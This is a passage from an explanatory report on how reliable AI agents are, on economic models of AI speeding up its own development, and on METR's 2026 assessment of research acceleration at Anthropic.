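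Their overall score excludes safety because an average can hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Two agents that fail equally often may therefore pose very different risks.

### Uneven ability

AI systems often do poorly at work that people find easy, even when they excel at work that people find hard. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly mastered FrontierMath's hardest problems, also had the best score on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. Yet given three identical attempts at each task, it succeeded every time on fewer than half of them, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, the agents tested failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases.

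Ability also varies within a single profession. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software for running finished models. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

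Early systems are impressive at some tasks and unreliable at others partly because reinforcement learning suits work that a computer can check. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. A general improvement in AI may therefore bring dependable programming years before dependable judgement. A developer could gain a large advantage in one field without having a system that can run a company or a government.

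### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from a demonstration to a dependable service. In 2005 a car from Stanford University won a 132-mile driverless race across the Mojave Desert. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, didn't open a service without human drivers to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

Ord's model helps explain the delay. Suppose a car has an even chance of driving 132 miles without a serious mistake. At a constant failure rate, it makes a serious mistake about every 190 miles on average. If the public will accept only one per million miles, the car must become more than 5,000 times as reliable, which takes a little over 12 doublings. Even if reliability doubled every year, the service would arrive about 12 years after the demonstration.

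AI agents may not need as long as self-driving cars to become reliable enough to use, because a programmer can discard bad code more easily than a car can recover from a mistake at speed. The comparison with cars is closer for work in which mistakes are irreversible, such as surgery or the control of weapons.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, thinks people read far too much into METR's chart. When the result for Mythos Preview came out in May 2026, some commentators said the model had outgrown METR's tasks. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only because METR asked for 50% success, and that the existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a chart of 50% success doesn't measure it.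 He also argues that tools such as code interpreters produced much of the recent progress and may help far less outside programming and mathematics.

Marcus is right that the chart can't show whether a model is ready to work unattended. It is better evidence of how fast models are improving. In METR's original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

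An unreliable system can still be useful if someone checks its work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends 15 minutes checking and, on average, another 30 redoing failures, which saves 15 minutes per task. With these numbers, the agent saves time if it succeeds on more than 25% of tasks.

Repeated attempts can help more. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 50% success rate has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and a 99.9% chance in ten. But GPT-5's results show why real gains may be smaller. If a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, ten attempts raise its success rate from 50% to only about 67%.

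Tasks far beyond an agent's horizon also take many attempts. In Ord's original model, an agent needs two attempts on average for a task as long as its 50% horizon, four for one twice as long, and 1,024 for one ten times as long. Someone must then recognise the successful attempt. If 1% of answers are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. Retrying therefore works best where checking is quick and accurate, as in programming or formal mathematics.

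Tolerance for failure also depends on what the user wants. A hospital whose AI gets 95% of prescriptions right would harm patients regularly. An attacker whose AI has only a 5% chance of breaking into any one of 100 computer networks has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent and early failures don't alert the other targets. People seeking power may also accept more failures because others suffer the damage. But a ruler who replaces soldiers with AI systems needs those systems to work during a revolt.

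### When a small gain changes how people use AI

A steady improvement in reliability can make AI suddenly more useful when people no longer need to check its work. In the example of the one-hour task, suppose that an uncaught mistake is as bad as losing ten hours of work. Checking every attempt is then worthwhile until the agent succeeds about 97% of the time. Above that rate, it is better to accept the occasional mistake.

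At a 97% success rate, an employee who checks every attempt and redoes the failures spends about 17 minutes per task and can handle about 28 tasks in an eight-hour day. At 98%, the employer can stop checking, so the number of tasks no longer depends on the employee's time. If the chance of failure is constant over the course of a task and horizons double every three and a half months, going from 97% to 98% takes about two months. Going from 50% to 97% takes about 16 months, during which a person still has to check every task.

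When checking stops being worthwhile depends on who bears the damage from mistakes. If the employer bears only two hours' worth of damage per mistake and the public bears the rest, the employer saves money by removing the human check once the agent succeeds 75% of the time.

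## Economic models of AI speeding up its own development

AI companies use their own agents to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. Economists have adapted their models of innovation to find out when this feedback would cause an intelligence explosion and when it would die away.

### How a curve with no jump can explode

The simplest model keeps the stock of computer chips fixed and follows only software efficiency, which is how much useful work AI systems get out of a given amount of computing power. It has three parts:

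1. Research raises software efficiency.
2. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.
3. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.

Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The returns to research, or *r*, measure this difficulty. They are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *A* is efficiency, *E* is the total research to date, and both start at 1, then:

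*A* = *E*^*r*

To double *A*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as many automated researchers are now at work. If they get through twice as much in a day, the time each doubling takes, relative to the last, is:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

Each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last when *r* is 1.2, so progress accelerates, and about 1.19 times as long when *r* is 0.8, so progress slows down. Economists often write the same model as a growth equation, in which the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*). The exponent is positive when *r* is above 1, so growth gets faster as efficiency rises.

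The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 36 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 143 days | 30 days | 11 days |
| Time until efficiency has risen a thousandfold | 2 years | 300 days | 188 days |
| Time until efficiency has risen a millionfold | 13.5 years | 600 days | 248 days |

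With an *r* of 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take only about 275 days, roughly nine times as long as the first doubling. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1.

This curve has no jumps. If developers released an update whenever efficiency had risen by 10%, updates would come out about every four days at first and about twice a day by the twentieth doubling, but each would still be only 10% more efficient than the last.

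### Davidson's 2023 forecast

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts this feedback into a much larger model, which also includes investment, chip design and the wider economy. Davidson ranks AI systems by the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. He estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need between ten and a billion times as much of this "effective compute" as AI able to do 20% of them. The most likely values are around 10,000 times as much.

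In Davidson's central scenario, effective compute at first grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase would take four years, but AI's growing contribution to research shortens this, and he expected the rise from 20% to 100% to take about three years. These percentages are the share of tasks that employers could profitably hand over to AI with less than a year of preparation, whether or not they do so.

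Davidson then expected AI to far surpass people within another 1 to 12 months. In one of his examples, a developer that switched a tenth of its computers from training AI to running it would have 100 million automated researchers. He assumed that doubling software efficiency would by then take 4 million years of one researcher's work, about 100 times as much as when he wrote. The 100 million researchers could do that work in about two weeks, though Davidson gives a rounded figure of a month.

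On Christiano's test, Davidson expected a couple of doublings of world output to each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before. By his thresholds, a quarter would count as fast and a third as between slow and fast. He also gave more than a 20% chance to a doubling taking less than an eighth as long as the one before.

These forecasts date from 2023, and some of their inputs now look wrong. For example, Davidson expected investors to recognise AI's importance and greatly increase their spending in about 2034. His central date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043. The three-year estimate depends on a guess about how much more computing power the last 80% of tasks require, and not directly on these dates.

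### Forethought's estimates of *r*

Davidson and Daniel Eth later considered software progress alone in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from the point when AI can do every part of AI research. The computers used to train such a system might then be able to run millions of copies of it. But if each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

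Davidson and Eth estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guess that fully automating AI research would cut this to a month or two. This first acceleration comes from the sudden abundance of automated researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same effect across all of science. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. AI adds little to the combined research effort until it rivals the human contribution, after which the total grows at nearly AI's rate.

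Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on *r*, which researchers estimate by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, for example, efficiency on large problems grew by a median of 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of about 4. Most of the other estimates Forethought reports come from Epoch AI.

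| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for image recognition is among the most relevant to modern AI, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures how efficiently researchers train AI models, while the simple economic model concerns how efficiently they run them.

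Davidson and Eth think these figures leave out a lot of progress. Better ways of using a trained model could double *r*, and new abilities, which efficiency figures don't capture, could double it again. They first estimate a range of about 1 to 4, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more computing power every year and automated researchers in this scenario would not.

The pace of progress varies greatly across this range. If the first doubling takes 30 days, a thousandfold gain takes about 99 days with an *r* of 2, but 84 years with an *r* of 0.5. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" if the supply of chips is fixed and people don't intervene, but most of the adjustments behind that view are judgements rather than measurements.

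Progress could still be very fast for a while even as it slows down. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Davidson and Eth think frontier AI may already improve by about this much each year from software, chips and spending combined. But the thirtyfold software improvement would come when AI could already do all AI research, and halting chip production wouldn't prevent it.

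### How large an explosion could be

The size of an explosion depends on how far software can improve before *r* falls below 1. In the table for the simple model, with an *r* of 1.2, the efficiency gain grows from a thousandfold to a millionfold in 60 days. A mistake about that limit therefore changes the predicted size of the explosion far more than its predicted length.

Researchers know very little about this ceiling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated it partly by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. In a comment on the work, one of the two researchers called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations. A wider range would give more weight to extremely large explosions.

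### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

People still do much of the research, so the present feedback is weaker than in Forethought's scenario. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate its strength. Let *s* be the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Progress speeds up by itself, without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, if:

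*r* × *s* > 1

The simple model of full automation assumes that *s* is 1. To compare this with the present, Cunningham and colleagues use three estimates:

- Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- A doubling of software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
- Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out at about 9% a point.

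If each point adds 9% to research effort, doubling software efficiency raises that effort by about 48%. But with an *r* of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so each doubling takes longer than the last. For doublings to keep a steady pace, each point would have to add about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

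Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. In their model, if the 9% figure stayed constant, software would eventually improve more than twice as fast as it would with the same growth in people and chips but no help from AI.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the conclusion. By one estimate they cite, software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If all the productivity gain came from the last 8, each of those added about 19%.

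Other corrections weaken the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a wider survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point. Labour is also only one input to research, so a large gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by less.

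In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair, because the numbers suggest that AI hasn't yet crossed the threshold but can't show how far away it is.

### The case that diminishing returns will win

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more resources than the last. They concluded from their model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

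But an explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find. Even with an *r* of 3, each doubling of efficiency takes 26% more research than the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point about technology in general. Economists have found rising research effort and falling research productivity in many industries, but progress can still accelerate if enough people work in parallel and share their results.

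How much harder progress becomes also depends on how people measure it. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 17% more training compute than the last. On such a scale, each point requires more compute than the one before even when the underlying returns stay the same.

Ramez Naam adds that faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money, and that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe. Suppose doubling the number of automated researchers raises the pace by only 41%, because they duplicate one another's work. If *r*, estimated from past growth rates, is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 0.94 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. The explosion would be slower, but the threshold for *r* would still be 1.

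Naam also sees no acceleration in the public record so far, and reads OpenAI's data as showing that agents still automate only short pieces of research. The lack of visible acceleration is weak evidence against a future explosion, because when *r* is only slightly above 1, the first few doublings look much like steady exponential growth, and researchers' measurements are too imprecise to tell the two apart.

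### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If the number of automated researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, most of the researchers may be left waiting for results.

The effect depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. A standard formula in economics combines labour *L* and computing power *K* into research effort:

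effort = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

When *ρ* is negative, labour and computing power are complements, so a shortage of either limits the total. When it is positive, they are substitutes. At zero, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. If computing power stays fixed, extra labour has the following effects:

| Increase in research labour | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
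| Hundredfold | 3.3 times the effort | 10 times | 30 times |
| Millionfold | 4 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

Davidson used −0.5 in his 2023 model, based on similar cases in other parts of the economy. With that value and the equal weights in this table, adding automated researchers could raise effort no more than fourfold unless someone also added chips or reduced the compute each experiment needs.

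Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that labour and computing power might be substitutes, since researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and choose better ones. They tried to estimate how far one input can replace the other from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

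Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Davidson and Eth note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If small experiments usually predict the results of large ones this well, a fixed supply of hardware limits progress much less.

There is some evidence that the benefit of better algorithms depends on how much compute developers have. A 2025 analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in the main stage of training raised efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier-sized models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either *T* or the quality of algorithms *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles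 capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. In that case, automated researchers could produce better algorithms that had no benefit until developers got more chips.

Training a frontier model takes chips and time, often several months. Davidson and Eth suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. They expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not to prevent one.

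In reality, chips wouldn't stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. This loop can help produce explosive growth even if software feedback alone is too weak. It is slower than software feedback because companies must build factories and data centres, and they may meet resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

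### Tasks that resist automation, and data

Human work limits progress in a similar way. Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly and people spend all their time on the other 10%. Research then speeds up at most tenfold. If people must do only 1%, the limit is a hundredfold. Much of the acceleration may therefore come from automating the last few tasks, such as choosing which problems are worth studying.

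AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement. If a piece of software already uses its chips at 50% of the theoretical maximum, even perfect researchers can only double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is holding it back. Early on, a spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

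Data could also limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Some researchers think most of what is counted as algorithmic progress has come from better data. Developers can improve their existing text only to a limited extent by filtering it, but AI systems might be able to design new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many of these tasks as exist now.

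AI self-improvement would work best in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could become much better at improving its own algorithms while its judgement and its usefulness to most of the economy improved more slowly.

### What outsiders can't measure

Four quantities matter most in these models: the returns to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, how far labour can replace computing power, and the ceiling on software efficiency. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say experts "disagree wildly" about how much automated researchers would accelerate progress.

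Estimates of *r* are uncertain partly because companies have published little about the computing power behind models released since 2024. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's improvement came from better software. The number of researchers is also hard to find, since company headcounts include many people who don't do research.

The effect of better AI on research effort is even less certain, and METR calls the link between AI capability and the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

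Companies could measure some of this themselves. In the most informative test, a company would randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to its research teams, then compare their progress. A much cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

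## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the data that would show how much AI speeds up research, and they rarely let outsiders see it. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined the company's internal records to judge how fast its models were improving and how much of that improvement was due to AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

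METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The researchers held about 15 interviews with key staff. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

The main public measure from inside AI companies is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

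METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty. Most staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because compute hasn't been growing faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

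If the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast. A doubled pace of 2 would consist of the old pace of 1, 0.8 from AI and 0.2 from other causes, so the pace without AI would be 1.2.

Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

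METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

### How firm the estimate is

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

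The result also depends on the rate of progress in the earlier period. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate for that period were 20 points a year, the recent trend would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. However, METR says its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

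In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have been later than OpenAI to benefit from training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, a cause that has little to do with AI agents. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor. nostalgebraist also points out that if the whole frontier had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, which it isn't.

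OpenAI's figures give this explanation some support. The company also uses agents heavily in its research, but scores on its version of the index have risen at close to the rate that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier as a whole. If agents alone could double the pace of progress, OpenAI's scores would probably have risen faster.

Catching up on reasoning would raise Anthropic's pace once and then leave it steady, while feedback from AI would continue to raise it. The recent rises that METR mentions fit the feedback explanation better, but the public can't examine most of the evidence for those rises.

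### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. METR says readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

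ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary.

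METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

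The difference between "just below 2" and "about 2" matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

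McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover the speed of progress at the company and where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable.

### Staff estimates and lines of code

In October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

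METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and an employee who finishes tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey because its sample was small, because of how it framed its questions, and because people find it hard to estimate their own speed-up.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could do four hours of work, including thinking, writing and meetings, in every hour. Redwood Research considers a gain this large very unlikely.

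Records of computer code are more objective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase means for research. His simplest model assumes that a researcher used to spend a fraction *β* of the time on coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If the output of code rises by a factor of *M*, the researcher's total output rises by:

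*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, total output grows by a factor of about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if coding substitutes better or worse for other work. It changes more if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and total output only doubles. Kwa's best guess is a factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

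Research also needs computing power, so a company's progress speeds up less than its researchers' output does. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the overall speed-up, with computing power held fixed, is *U*^0.55. Researchers who produce 2.8 times as much would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to produce 3.5 times as much. If Anthropic's employees really were 12 times as productive at all their work, the pace would be almost four times as fast. That is about twice METR's central estimate and well above the threefold speed-up that METR said wouldn't surprise it.

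### Trials with software developers

METR has also measured the effect of AI on programmers in randomised trials. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the summary of the first trial, which ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

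The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

In August 2025 METR began another trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 others, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
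|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them in the later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers in the later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some of the people who expected the most from it declined to take part. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

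This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 80% on half of them and saves nothing on the other half. AI then saves 40% overall, but a trial that includes only the tasks where it saves nothing would find no effect. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

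METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, but can't estimate by how much. The first trial remains good evidence that people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their work. But it provides little evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, where employees have much better models and more practice with them.

### How much research AI leads

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so rating errors could affect the result.

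Even if the ratings are right, they don't show how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. So at least some of a 1.7-fold speedup would have to come from help with research that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that such help was the main source of the acceleration.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This projection extends a six-month trend a long way, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

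OpenAI's records of its agents' work show slower progress than Todd's extrapolation might suggest. In September, Ramez Naam interpreted them as showing no improvement. In a newer analysis, he finds that the length of tasks the agents complete 80% of the time grew from June to October, but far more slowly than METR's trend implies. He says Anthropic hasn't published comparably detailed data, so outsiders can't check whether its agents do better.

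In OpenAI's figures, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed also rose, from 13% in March to 35% in October. If the agents' failure rate is constant during a task, their 50% time horizon nearly doubled in those seven months. If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, as Hamilton estimates, the horizon roughly tripled. At METR's recent rate, it would have quadrupled. Harder assignments may again hide some of the agents' progress.

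### How unreleased models can make steady progress look like a jump

Outsiders often can't use a company's best model. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. METR dates such models from the day most employees could use them, so it can include them in the same trend as public ones.

A gap between internal and public models can mislead outsiders. Suppose a company's models improve steadily by 2.5 points a month on a capability index. The company finishes a new model every two months but releases only one in four.

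| Month | Best internal model | Best public model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 155 | 150 |
| 4 | 160 | 150 |
| 6 | 165 | 150 |
| 8 | 170 | 170 |

Employees see four steps of 5 points each, while outsiders see no progress for eight months and then a jump of 20 points, as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If outsiders expected the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier, the new model would seem about nine months ahead of the trend, although someone who knew the internal rate would have predicted its score exactly.

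Outsiders who can't see unreleased models can also mistake a lasting acceleration for a single jump, like the apparent step at Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's unreleased models continue to improve faster than the old trend, which makes a single step much less likely. Including these models also raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's estimate of 1.9.

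But the internal data don't completely rule out a jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. The gap between internal and public models is sometimes small. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were within 1.7 points of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

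The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, also quoted by thezvi, estimates very roughly that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Even if the public had the same models, the companies could do much more with them.

Evaluations of released models can't show these differences. Kinniment and colleagues used only public models for METR's update of 20 November, so the results may lag behind what the companies already have. If a company withholds a model but uses it to develop the next one, its research can speed up before regulators or rivals know the model exists, and this secrecy can itself give the company power.

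### What forecasters expected

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a pilot study of what forecasters expect from such an acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains why they considered the question urgent. If recent trends continue, in under a decade AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Some economic models predicted that such agents could then compress many years of progress into months.

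Anthropic's acceleration has come before agents can reliably do such projects alone, and it is much smaller than the tenfold speedup needed to fit five years of progress into six months. A doubled pace fits two years of progress into one.

Even a doubling surprised many specialists. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, because it had assumed that diminishing returns and the need for more computing power would hold progress back unless some other input grew remarkably fast.

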